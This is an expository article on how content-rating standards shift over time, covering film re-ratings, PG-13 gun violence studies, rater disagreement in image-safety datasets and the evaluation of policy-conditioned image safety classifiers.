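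The board's officers seem to have noticed the word before. In the BBFC's entry for *Mary Poppins*, the notes for the 2013 cinema release already call it an "outdated discriminatory term", but the advice beside that rating was that the film contained nothing likely to offend or harm. If the notes date from 2013, the board described the film in almost the same words both times but rated it differently. In the notation used for age-rating questionnaires, the rule r_g would have changed while the description d(x) stayed the same.

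Older discs of *Mary Poppins* still carry a U. In March 2024, the board also gave a PG to a version for disc and streaming, with the same "discriminatory language" warning as the cinema version. A family could therefore own the film on a disc rated U and stream it with the newer warning.

The new rating drew 56 of the 224 complaints the BBFC received about its classifications in 2024, more than any other film (Euronews, 2025). Most complainants presumably thought the PG too strict. That year, 13 people complained that *Dune: Part Two* was too violent for a 12A and ten that *Saltburn* was too disturbing for a 15, according to Screen Daily. These numbers are tiny compared with the films' audiences, so they are poor evidence of what the public as a whole wanted.

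Eight of the ten films in the table moved to a higher rating, but journalists and press officers may be more likely to mention increases. The BBFC has historically lowered more ratings than it has raised, according to ITV News' *Why has Mary Poppins' UK age rating been and what prompted its reclassification?*. A lower rating doesn't always show that the standard has relaxed. When the BBFC first rated *The Karate Kid*, in 1984, it had no category between PG and 15, and the film may always have belonged between the two.

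In 2020, cinemas filled gaps in their schedules with old family films, which allows a rough estimate of how often ratings change. The BBFC's *Classifying content during COVID-19* reports a total of 619 cinema films, of which one in 23, or about 27, were resubmissions. It names four that changed category, so at least about 15 per cent of the resubmitted films did. That rate would be too high for most labelled datasets, but some of the films were about 40 years old, and each of the four moved by only one step.

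### Gun violence under the PG-13 label

Re-rated films show how ratings change when the content stays the same. Finding out whether the content of films with a given rating has changed requires measuring many years of films in the same way. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center have done this for gun violence.

*Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, 2013) covers 945 films, 15 of the 30 top-grossing films from each year between 1950 and 2012. Coders divided each film into five-minute segments and marked those that contained violence. For films released from 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, they also marked segments in which a character shot a person or other living target with a hand-held gun. Energy beams counted, but cannons, hunting and target practice did not. Nobody told the coders a film's year or rating,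 though they must have recognised some of them. Their inter-rater reliability for gun violence was 0.91, on a measure where 1 is full agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

The overall rate of violence more than doubled between 1950 and 2012. Gun violence followed a different path under each rating:

- In G and PG films it fell slightly after 1985.
- In R films it showed no trend.
- In PG-13 films it started at zero in 1985 and 1986 and then rose. From 2009 it was at least as high as in R films, and in 2012 it was above the R average.

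The Annenberg researchers have described the rise in PG-13 films as both a doubling and a tripling. Neither figure means much when the starting point is zero, and the comparison with R films is more informative.

The pattern continued through 2015, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017). Nine of the 22 five-minute segments in *G.I. Joe: Retaliation*, a PG-13 film from 2013, contain gun violence. The share of PG-13 films in the top 30 also rose, from less than a third in 1985–87 to more than half in 2013–15, while the share of R films fell from 40 to 23 per cent.

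In a more recent sample of 330 popular films from 2000 to 2021, gun violence as a share of violent segments rose by about 200 per cent, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Rise in Gun Violence in Top U.S. Movies* (2025). This figure combines all ratings, so it doesn't show whether PG-13 films still contain more gun violence than R films.

These counts measure how many segments show characters shooting one another, not how many shots they fire or how much blood the audience sees. CARA's criteria put more weight on the style of the violence. *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2017) quotes a passage under which a PG-13 film generally can't have violence that is both realistic and either extreme or persistent. It can have a great deal of unrealistic violence. The head of CARA told a journalist that fights between comic-book characters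 were less realistic and "neither graphic nor brutal".

This gives producers a way to stay just below the threshold for an R. A PG-13 film can sell tickets to teenagers who come without an adult, so a studio has good reason to keep the shooting and remove the blood. Daniel Romer, who led several of the Annenberg studies, thinks filmmakers clean up the effects of violence to get a PG-13 and a wider audience, and that the result may be just as harmful to young viewers (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2018). The filmmakers who cut and resubmit their work to CARA do the same thing on a smaller scale.

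The explanation fits the evidence, because PG-13 violence grew mainly in a form that the criteria tolerate. But studios may also have made more superhero films because audiences liked them, or CARA's raters may have become more lenient. If raters had mainly been letting milder R films through as PG-13, the films left in R should have been more violent on average. Average gun violence in R films stayed flat, which is some evidence against this kind of leniency, but not conclusive, because the mix of genres in each category also changed. A direct test would be to have current raters judge films from the 1980s without knowing their original ratings.

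Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, accepted in 2013 that films had probably become more violent. "The question for me is 'so what?'" he told Newsday. His own studies had found no link between media violence and violence by young people, which was then at its lowest level in 40 years. Bushman and colleagues disagree, citing decades of experiments in which violent media or the sight of a weapon made people more aggressive.

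Gun deaths among young Americans have since risen, so part of Ferguson's argument is out of date. The 2025 Annenberg analysis found that gun violence in films and the use of guns in killings of 15- to 24-year-olds increased together. This is weak evidence that one caused the other, and the trend in films matched gun purchases just as closely. Ferguson's question about harm therefore remains open. But CARA aims to reflect parents' values rather than research on harm. A parent who remembers the PG-13 films of 1986 would expect far less shooting than those of 2012 contained, whether or not the shooting harms children.

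### Judges who get used to the material

People's ratings can also change after they repeatedly watch violent or sexual scenes. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2014) showed 1,000 American parents six short violent or sexual scenes in random order, from films such as *Casino Royale*, *8 Mile* and *Die Hard*. After each scene, parents gave the youngest age at which they thought a child should see the film.

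| Type of scene | Average minimum age after the first scene | After the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Sex | 17.2 | 14.0 |

In about 20 minutes, the age parents considered suitable fell from roughly that for an R to roughly that for a PG-13. The scenes were shown in random order, so milder scenes at the end can't explain the drop. Parents who watched violent scenes also became more lenient about sex, and those who watched sex scenes became more lenient about violence, which surprised the researchers. *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2014) reports that among parents who had watched at least 11 films in the previous week, the age fell from 16.6 to 12.

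Emotional numbing is one explanation, but parents may also have been working out how to use the scale. A parent who says 17 after the first scene, without knowing what is coming, might lower the age after finding that the other films are similar.

A second experiment, reported in *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018), found a much weaker effect. The researchers showed 610 parents four 90-second scenes of gun violence, with the blood and suffering edited out. One group saw violence that seemed justified, such as the father rescuing his daughter in *Taken*, and the other saw violence that seemed less justified. Parents became more upset as they watched, and the minimum age they thought suitable for viewers did not fall steeply as it had in the first experiment. Only the group watching justified violence became somewhat more accepting.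 The researchers note that parents in this experiment saw fewer scenes than those in the earlier one and were already less restrictive after the first scene.

Parents thought justified violence was suitable from about age 15 and unjustified violence from about 16. Whether they thought the character was right predicted their answers better than how upset they felt. The scenes came from different films, so they also differed in other ways. Still, the result is a problem for any label based on pixels, because a still of a man firing a gun may not show whether he is defending his family. Romer suggested that parents might want a new PG-15 rating for intense violence (Annenberg Public Policy Center).

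Romer's comments on the 2014 results support CARA's practice of spacing out screenings of a resubmitted film. He thought a rater could lower a film's rating from R to PG-13 "just by watching it a second time", even if the producer had changed nothing. Neither experiment tested this, because parents saw scenes from different films rather than the same film twice.

Spacing out the screenings doesn't reduce the exposure that comes with the job. CARA rates about ten to twelve films a week, although not every rater watches every film, so its raters may have more in common with the heaviest viewers in the 2014 experiment than with ordinary parents. Written criteria, group discussion and the seven-year limit on raters' service help, but regular surveys of parents who aren't raters would better show whether the raters' standards have drifted from those of the parents they represent.

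### New categories and new guidance

When a standard no longer fits, an institution can add a category, revise its guidelines or change how it enforces a law. Before 1984, any American film too strong for a G and too mild for an R was rated PG. Parents objected that PG covered too wide a range, especially after the PG-rated *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, in which a villain pulls out a man's heart. The Motion Picture Association of America created PG-13 that year.

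The new PG-13 rating also changed what PG meant. A PG from 1983 could cover material that would get a PG-13 a few years later, and *Temple of Doom* still carries its original PG. Someone who combined PG films from both periods into one training set would treat two standards as one.

X, once the highest American film rating, came to suggest pornography without any decision by the ratings board to change its standard. The Motion Picture Association of America had never registered X as a trademark, so pornographers could put it on their own films, often as XXX. Many newspapers came to refuse advertisements for X-rated films, and many cinemas refused to show them, which hurt serious films for adults. In 1990 the association replaced X with NC-17, which it did register, and Philip Kaufman's *Henry & June* became the first film to receive the new rating. The change did not remove the stigma, and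 most American cinemas still refuse to show NC-17 films.

The BBFC's scheduled consultations limit how far its guidelines can fall behind public opinion, but a film can keep its old rating through any number of guideline revisions if nobody resubmits it. *Mary Poppins* kept its U until a distributor resubmitted it for a 60th-anniversary re-release.

Obscenity law can change without new wording. The *Miller* test in the United States refers to contemporary standards, so each jury applies the standards of its own time. In England and Wales, the Obscene Publications Act still depends on whether material tends to "deprave and corrupt". But in January 2019 the Crown Prosecution Service revised its guidance on what to prosecute. Earlier guidance had listed sexual acts that prosecutors commonly treated as obscene, including some that consenting adults could lawfully perform. Under the new guidance,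 prosecutors would normally not bring charges over pornography if it showed lawful, consensual acts, involved no serious harm or other crime, and was likely to reach only adults.

Under the same law, the Obscene Publications Act 1959, a pornographic film could have been a realistic target for prosecution in 2018 but not in 2019, because prosecutors had changed their guidance. Juries helped to bring about the change. In 2012, for example, a London jury acquitted Michael Peacock, who had sold DVDs showing several of the acts listed in the earlier guidance. A dataset labelled from the statute alone would not reflect this change, because it came from the guidance and jury verdicts.

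### What happens to a fixed set of labels

Suppose a developer pays people to label 10,000 images and they mark 1,000 as unsafe. Five years later the policy has become stricter about bloody violence and more relaxed about cannabis. Under the new policy, 100 of the images marked safe are unsafe, and 60 of those marked unsafe are safe. As a result, 160 labels, or 1.6 per cent, are now wrong, even though the images haven't changed.

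If y(x, t) is the correct label for image x at time t, the error in labels made at time 0 is the share of images for which y(x, t) differs from y(x, 0). This error is the sum of false negatives (harmful images still marked safe) and false positives (acceptable images still marked unsafe). In this example, they are 1.0 and 0.6 per cent. The error can shrink if a standard returns to what it was, but the labels do not update on their own.

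The old labels miss 100 of the 1,040 images that are unsafe under the new policy, or nearly 10 per cent. The overall error is only 1.6 per cent because most images are far from the borderline. The developer could easily overlook these misses by tracking only the proportion of unsafe images, which has risen from 10 to just 10.4 per cent.

Changing the classifier's threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. A lower threshold might catch more of the newly forbidden violence, but it would also flag more cannabis. This is a realistic difficulty, because the BBFC's 2014 and 2024 revisions each tightened some standards and relaxed others. Separate scores for violence, sex and drugs would help, as they would with differences between countries. But a single score for sex couldn't represent a policy that had become stricter about sex scenes and more relaxed about sexual jokes.

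Old labels can also cause mistakes when the standard stays the same and the content changes. The PG-13 films in the 1985 and 1986 samples had no gun violence, while the R films had plenty. A classifier trained on those films could learn that a shooting means an R, and it would be right nearly every time as long as PG-13 films rarely showed guns. By 2012 it would give an R to many bloodless action films that CARA had rated PG-13, even though CARA might have applied the same rule, based on blood and realism, in both periods.

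If the people labelling images also become more lenient as they work, their labels will be inconsistent even when new. They could mark an image safe near the end of a long queue that they would have marked unsafe near the beginning. The two experiments with parents gave different estimates of the size of this effect, but developers can easily check for it by repeating a few images at different points in the queue.

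To detect a change in the standard, a developer needs to record the date of each label and the policy it followed, then ask people to judge some of the images again later. In the example, a random sample of 500 images would contain about eight labels that had become wrong, too few to show reliably which way the policy had changed. Sampling more heavily from borderline images would find more of these labels at the same cost. The BBFC also concentrates its questions to the public on borderline cases.

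## What happens when many people rate the same image

If a developer asks people to relabel old images, some labels will change even if the standard hasn't, because people disagree about images even when they judge them at the same time. Researchers have measured this disagreement by showing the same images to many people within a short period.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two raters will give some images the same label by luck, so the share of matching labels can be misleading. Suppose each of them marks 50 of 100 images unsafe, and their labels match on 90. If they had labelled at random at the same rates, about 50 labels would have matched. Inter-rater reliability measures how far they got from chance towards full agreement:

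reliability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90 of 100 images and would agree on 50 by chance, reliability is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.8. Now suppose each rater marks only 10 images unsafe, and their labels still match on 90 images, with five marked unsafe by both and 85 marked safe by both. Chance agreement is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, and reliability falls to about 0.44. Each rater agrees with only half of the other's unsafe labels.

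In *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labelled generated images that used animals and a toy character to mock ethnic and religious groups. The annotators agreed on 96 per cent of labels. But about 96 per cent of the images were hateful, and two people who each randomly labelled that share of images as hateful would have agreed about 92 per cent of the time. By the formula above, reliability was only around one half.

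### The DIVE study

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of 637 people's ratings of 1,000 generated images. They divided the raters by gender (men and women), age (18–27, 28–43, and 44 or over) and ethnicity (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian), which gave 30 groups of similar size. Each person rated about 50 images, and each image received ratings from at least 20 of the groups.

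The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge in which people searched for innocent-looking prompts that produced harmful pictures. Of the 1,000 images, 450 were in the set for bias (hate or stereotypes), 300 for sexually explicit content and 250 for violence. Raters saw each image with its prompt, such as "beautiful secretary" or "people being taken by a tornado". They rated how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful they thought other people would find it, on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" (0) to "completely harmful" (4). They could also answer "unsure", select reasons and write comments.

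Overall reliability was 0.24, much closer to chance than to full agreement. But the researchers had deliberately favoured images that divided earlier raters, five people trained in safety policy who had labelled every image in the challenge. Either all five or none of them had said "unsafe" for 78 per cent of the roughly 5,200 images in the original pool, compared with 42 per cent of those in DIVE.

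The figure of 0.24 is therefore weak evidence of how much people agree about ordinary images. People would surely give the same label to far more holiday photographs than disputed pictures, although the chance-corrected figure could still be low if nearly every photograph was safe. Reliability also varies with the material. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people used a five-point scale to rate how harmful AI models' responses to text and image prompts were, and the reliability of their ratings was about 0.80.

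### How much the groups differed

Rastogi and colleagues compared groups of raters by estimating the probability that a person from one group would give a higher score than a person from another. A probability of 0.5 means no difference. The comparisons controlled for the image's topic and the raters' other demographic characteristics.

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
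| Women score higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters score higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 score higher than ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The differences between groups are statistically clear but modest. When rating harm to themselves, women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77.

Age, gender and ethnicity leave most of the disagreement unexplained, because people also disagreed a great deal with others in their own group. Reliability was 0.26 among Black raters and 0.23 between Black raters and everyone else. For men, both figures were 0.24. Among groups defined by both age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the most cohesive relative to outsiders, but their reliability was still only 0.33.

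The gaps between groups narrowed when people estimated harm to others, probably because they were all predicting the reactions of roughly the same public, whereas their own reactions depended more on their own experience. CARA's raters similarly estimate what most parents would want. A developer could make labels more consistent between groups by asking raters how an image would affect other people, but would learn less about how it affects the person looking at it.

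Groups may also use a scale differently. One person may give mostly 0s and 4s while another prefers the middle, even if they see the same harm. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed DIVE to separate differences in scale use from differences in perceived harm, by checking whether a group's higher scores went to images that a reference group considered more harmful.

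Of all the groups, Black raters had scores that matched those of everyone outside their group least well. This was not the case when each group's scores were compared with the trained raters' labels. The result suggests that Black raters disagreed with the rest of the crowd about which images were worse, as well as giving slightly higher scores overall. If so, a label based on the crowd's overall view would represent them poorly.

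To see how often the choice of raters would change a label, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores and converted the averages to safe or unsafe. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were likely to label 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images unsafe, depending on the group, when the other panel labelled them safe. That is about 6 per cent of the set, which the researchers had chosen for its disputed images. It would be a serious error rate for a classifier, but it is far smaller than one might expect from a reliability of 0.24.

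### Comparing the raters with safety labels

The researchers also compared three sources of yes/no labels for the same images. The trained raters' majority vote was "unsafe" for 24 per cent of the images, compared with 34 per cent for LlavaGuard and 25 per cent for ShieldGemma 2. All three sources labelled 51 per cent of the images safe, but only 9 per cent unsafe. They disagreed on the remaining 40 per cent.

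If the three had labelled independently at those rates, all three would have flagged only about 2 per cent of the images as unsafe. The actual overlap was larger, so they were detecting some of the same things. But ShieldGemma 2 and the trained raters flagged almost the same number of images without flagging the same ones, so a developer can't check that two sources of labels are interchangeable by comparing their totals.

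Measured against the 637 raters' judgments, the trained raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 all missed harmful images most often in the bias category. They unanimously passed 307 of the 450 bias images and unanimously flagged only 16. The trained raters and LlavaGuard missed fewer explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma 2 did better only on explicit ones.

Some of these misses reflect which harms each source covers. ShieldGemma 2, for example, has no category for stereotypes. The prompt matters too, because a picture of a glamorous woman at a desk may look like a stereotype only to someone who knows the user asked for a "beautiful secretary". The study can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the image. The researchers also took the higher of each person's two answers, then used the most common result as the image's score. This made the crowd's scores stricter and probably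 increased the number of apparent misses.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier analysis of the same ratings, and it calls the trained raters "experts". It reported that 25 per cent of images were rated safe by most experts but unsafe by the more diverse group. The reverse was true of some violent images. Since the two papers share their data, the earlier one doesn't independently confirm the later one. The earlier paper also mentions a study of text conversations in which experts were more likely than the crowd to say "unsafe", so experts aren't always more lenient.

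The researchers didn't know the experts' age, gender or ethnicity, so the difference between the experts and the crowd could come from training, background or both.

Training can also make people agree on harms that general classifiers don't detect. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) asked five disability experts to judge 2,400 generated images of everyday scenes. Half of the prompts were about people who are blind or have low vision, and half were about people with dwarfism. The experts used written guidelines that the researchers had checked with two advocacy organisations. Under these guidelines, an image is harmful if, for example, it shows blind people wearing blindfolds or adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters.

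On a sample of 100 images, the experts' reliability was 0.65 for the blindness guidelines and 0.97 for the dwarfism guidelines. They marked 32.2 and 37.5 per cent of the images harmful, respectively, although LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 had labelled all of them safe. The high reliability shows that the experts could apply the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't measure how many disabled people would agree with every rule.

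### Ratings in different countries

All of DIVE's raters lived in the United States or the UK, spoke fluent English and had agreed to take part in studies with harmful content. The ethnic categories were also broad. "East Asian", for instance, included people from the Middle East. So the differences between these groups are a poor guide to how ratings would differ between countries.

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Participants read descriptions of harmful posts rather than seeing the posts themselves. For each one, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers used the answers to rank 66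 types of harm in each country.

The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. Countries agreed more about the types of content at the top and bottom of the overall ranking than about those in the middle. Selling marijuana ranked much higher in Vietnam and Indonesia than in Brazil and the United States. The ranking of self-injury depictions differed by as much as 45 places between countries, and that of adult sexual activity by as much as 43.

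This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a type of harm can't be near the top or bottom overall unless most countries put it there. Each type also had only about 100 ratings per country, so some of the large differences in rank may be due to chance. But the broad finding that countries partly agree fits the film ratings.

The survey also shows how much information a scale can lose. Measured in money, Americans considered child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as serious as clickbait, but its score was less than twice clickbait's on a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was. Marking both unsafe would remove the difference altogether.

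For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated the captions of 300 memes and had at least five people in each of five countries decide whether each meme was hate speech. They took the majority verdict in each country. Chinese raters labelled 63 per cent of the memes hate speech and American raters 51 per cent. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 74 per cent of the memes, but the United States and India agreed on only 67 per cent. All five countries agreed on 44 per cent.

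Small panels can disagree even when they come from the same population. The researchers therefore drew pairs of random five-person panels from all the countries combined, and these disagreed 21 per cent of the time. The average disagreement between countries was 26 per cent, and between the United States and India it was 33 per cent. Nationality made a difference, but much of the disagreement would probably have occurred anyway. The comparison is rough because the random panels also contained people from different countries.

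Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain why raters in the two countries had disagreed. They classified 84.6 per cent of the reasons as cultural, 10.3 per cent as ambiguity or noise and 5.2 per cent as language errors. The cultural share is probably too high, since people asked to explain a disagreement between two countries tend to look for a cultural reason.

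People may not think of some harms that people elsewhere would notice. In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), participants at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India submitted more than 26,000 examples of harmful images from image generators. Some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated locally with witchcraft. The organisers encouraged participants to look for local problems, so the collection is good evidence that such harms exist, but not of how common they are.

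### Error, ambiguity and different values

People may disagree because some of them mislabelled an image that has a correct label, or because they understand the image equally well but have different values. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They also warn that agreement doesn't prove a label correct, because annotators may all have misunderstood the task in the same way.

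The group differences in DIVE are evidence that people's values or experiences affect their ratings, because random mistakes wouldn't make women's scores higher than men's across hundreds of images. But these differences were small. Most of the disagreement was between individuals, and could have come from personal values, carelessness or different ways of using the scale.

Having the same people rate the images again would help to separate these explanations, because someone with a settled objection would repeat it, while someone who had clicked the wrong button would probably choose differently. DIVE's raters saw each image only once, so we can't tell from the data how often they would have contradicted themselves.

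Disagreement concentrated on borderline cases is only weak evidence that people put the boundary in different places, because people who share a boundary also make most of their mistakes near it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines text posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, annotators disagreed about 67.9 per cent of offensive posts but only 35.5 per cent of normal ones, and many of the disputes were over whether a post was offensive or hateful. The paper treats this as a sign that the annotators drew the boundary differently. The evidence would be stronger if the same annotators were consistently stricter than the others.

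Some images have more than one plausible meaning. *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (2026) had annotators write both a harmless and a harmful interpretation of each meme in a Chinese set. They explained one meme about life before and after graduation as self-mocking humour, then had to look for a hostile meaning in it. Two people with the same values could label such a meme differently because they understood it differently.

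Raters can also disagree because some of them lack background knowledge. One meme in the five-country study had the caption "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German raters considered it hate speech. It alludes to New Year's Eve 2015, when hundreds of people reported sexual offences in Cologne and a dispute over refugees followed. A Mexican rater who learned this might agree with the Germans without changing their values. Giving raters more context could resolve this kind of disagreement, but not one over how offensive a joke must be to count as hateful.

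### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote works well if disagreement is mostly error. If each of five raters has an 80 per cent chance of giving the correct label, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. The vote discards mostly mistakes, but it also discards the information that some images were harder to label than others. It won't correct a misunderstanding that most of the raters share.

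Now suppose the disagreement is entirely about values, and 40 per cent of people consider an image harmful. A majority of a random panel of five will label it unsafe about 32 per cent of the time, while a much larger panel will almost always label it safe. The larger panel gives a more stable label, but it doesn't show that the 40 per cent are wrong, and the label doesn't record their disagreement.

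Smaller groups almost never win such a vote. If 10 per cent of people object to an image, objectors will form a majority on fewer than one in 100 random panels of five. People with dwarfism make up far less than 10 per cent of the population, so a general panel would be very unlikely to enforce guidelines like those of Xu and colleagues unless other raters already knew and accepted them.

Researchers can also remove a minority view before combining the ratings. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) asked people to rate how strongly generated images reflected stereotypes. One person's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.27 with the others' in one round and 0.30 in the next. The researchers excluded that person under a rule they had set in advance, leaving twelve raters. The rule prevented them from choosing whom to exclude after seeing the results, but it couldn't distinguish a careless rater from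 a careful one with unusual views.

Even when people agree on how serious an image is, someone has to decide where "unsafe" begins. The annotators for *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) rated images as safe, mild, moderate or extreme. The main analysis counts mild images as unsafe, but an alternative in the appendix counts them as safe. If five people rate an image safe, safe, mild, mild and moderate, the majority label is unsafe under the main analysis and safe under the alternative.

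A developer can preserve this information by keeping the individual ratings, the reasons for them and relevant details about the raters. A children's site could then block an image that 20 per cent of people consider harmful, while a news archive could allow it. Some training methods also use the spread of ratings in the reward, so they need a dataset that retains it.

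## How image classifiers perform when the rules or the context change

People agree more often when they work from the same written guidelines, as the disability experts did when they judged generated images. A policy-conditioned classifier, which labels images according to a policy the operator supplies, should offer the same advantage. One classifier can then serve a medical library, a children's site and a news archive, each with its own policy. Researchers test this by changing the policy for the same image and checking whether the label changes when it should.

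Older classifiers don't accept a policy at all. Their mistakes on works of art help explain why developers began building classifiers that do.

### Nudity classifiers and works of art

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), Riccio, Curto and colleagues tested the classifiers NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. They used 143 contemporary artworks that online platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. They counted every artwork as safe, so any artwork a classifier flagged was a false positive.

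| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with ten phrases | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Of the three nudity classifiers, Private Detector made the fewest mistakes on art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It did better on art because it flagged nudity less often in general, not because it was better at recognising art.

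NudeNet flagged 8.3 per cent of pictures of women and 5.5 per cent of pictures of men. Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 per cent respectively, and OpenNSFW2 flagged the two groups at almost the same rate overall. The 81 WikiArt images that all three classifiers flagged included 11 of the collection's 53 works by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova but only three of its 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Riccio and colleagues see this as a bias against certain styles, but the two painters' nudes may also differ in pose or explicitness.

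The researchers then retrained the classifiers on WikiArt nudes and pornography. All three became more than 95 per cent accurate on new images from those two sources, but only around 60 per cent accurate on the censored contemporary works, where Private Detector's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 57.9 per cent. The classifiers had probably learned to tell paintings from recent pornography. That is little help with contemporary art, since two-thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings.

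Adding text helped more. The researchers used CLIP to compare each picture with ten phrases, five for art (such as "Fine Art Nudity") and five for pornography (such as "Obscene Nudity"). CLIP made fewer mistakes on art than any of the three classifiers, though it missed 17 per cent of the pornography. The phrases defined the two classes better, but they were the same for every picture, so they gave no information about who had made a work or where it was on display.

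The false positive rates also depend on the researchers' decision to treat all art as safe. On a children's site that banned all nudity, many of the same flags would be correct.

### Adding a rule to a trained classifier

*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier, SafeVision, that takes its policy as part of the prompt. To ban something new, an operator writes a definition and a few examples in words, without collecting any images. The researchers tested this on eight categories missing from the training data: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. With four written examples for each, SafeVision did about as well as general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. A smaller version of SafeVision tended to use the categories it had learned in training, even when the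 prompt defined new ones.

Some of the comparisons with other classifiers are hard to interpret. LlavaGuard scored 92 per cent on a set of sexual images but zero on pictures of people hanging themselves. Self-harm is one of LlavaGuard's own nine categories, so it may have scored zero because its answers didn't match the test's category names, rather than because it classed the pictures as safe.

Each of the eight new categories also added a prohibition. A medical library or an art site needs a classifier to allow some images it was trained to flag, which may be harder than adding a prohibition.

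### Training on one policy and testing on another

SafeEditBench tests how classifiers handle changes to both the policy and the image. It contains 62 image pairs, which Piao and colleagues labelled under five policies. To make each pair, they took a harmful picture and had an image-editing model replace only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The two pictures otherwise look almost the same, so a classifier can't rely on the general look of the scene to tell them apart.

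The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text together), on labels from a single policy each. They then tested each copy under all five policies. The table gives F1 scores, except under L1, where it gives accuracy because no image is unsafe.

| Labels used in training | L1 (most permissive) | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
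| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

Even before this training, the model flagged more than half the images under a policy that made all of them safe. The copy trained on L1 learned to call everything safe. This is the most dramatic result in the table but the least informative, because "safe" was the only answer in its training data. Training on L4 is a more realistic test because L4 resembles mainstream rules. It raised the score under L4 by about 3 points and lowered the score under L5 by 12. A classifier tuned to one company's policy may therefore get worse at applying a stricter one, even when given the stricter policy.

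Piao and colleagues tried to avoid this with a two-stage method called SafeGuard-VL. In the first stage, the model learns to describe harmful images without labelling them. Its captions tended to leave out the worst details, so a second model added them back, and the first model trained on the fuller captions for about 100,000 images. The second stage trains the same classifier with reinforcement learning. The classifier receives an image and a policy, and earns a reward when its answer matches the correct label under that policy.

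On UnsafeBench, which has a single policy, the untrained model scored 41.7. Most of the gain came from the first training stage, in which the model learned to describe the images and its score rose to 67.0. The second stage raised the score to 72.2.

The gains across policies were much smaller. The untrained model averaged 48.7 on SafeEditBench. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the average to 45.6, and adding edited image pairs to the training data raised it to 49.4, barely above the untrained model. The reward still prevented a worse outcome, because QwenGuard, which learned from the same data by imitating the labels, scored only 32.8.

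### Recording attributes first, then applying rules

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a larger test called PolicyShiftBench, released in July 2026. It has 2,000 questions about 265 images, each of which asks whether an image is acceptable under a particular set of policies. The labels come from a four-step process:

1. Three vision-language models answer 53 yes/no questions about what an image shows, such as whether there are exposed genitals, a licence plate or a medical setting.
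2. The majority answer to each question becomes an attribute of the image.
3. A short computer program applies one policy in each of seven risk categories, including nudity, violence, privacy and regulated goods, and returns "block" or "pass".
4. The image is unsafe if any category blocks it and safe if all seven pass it.

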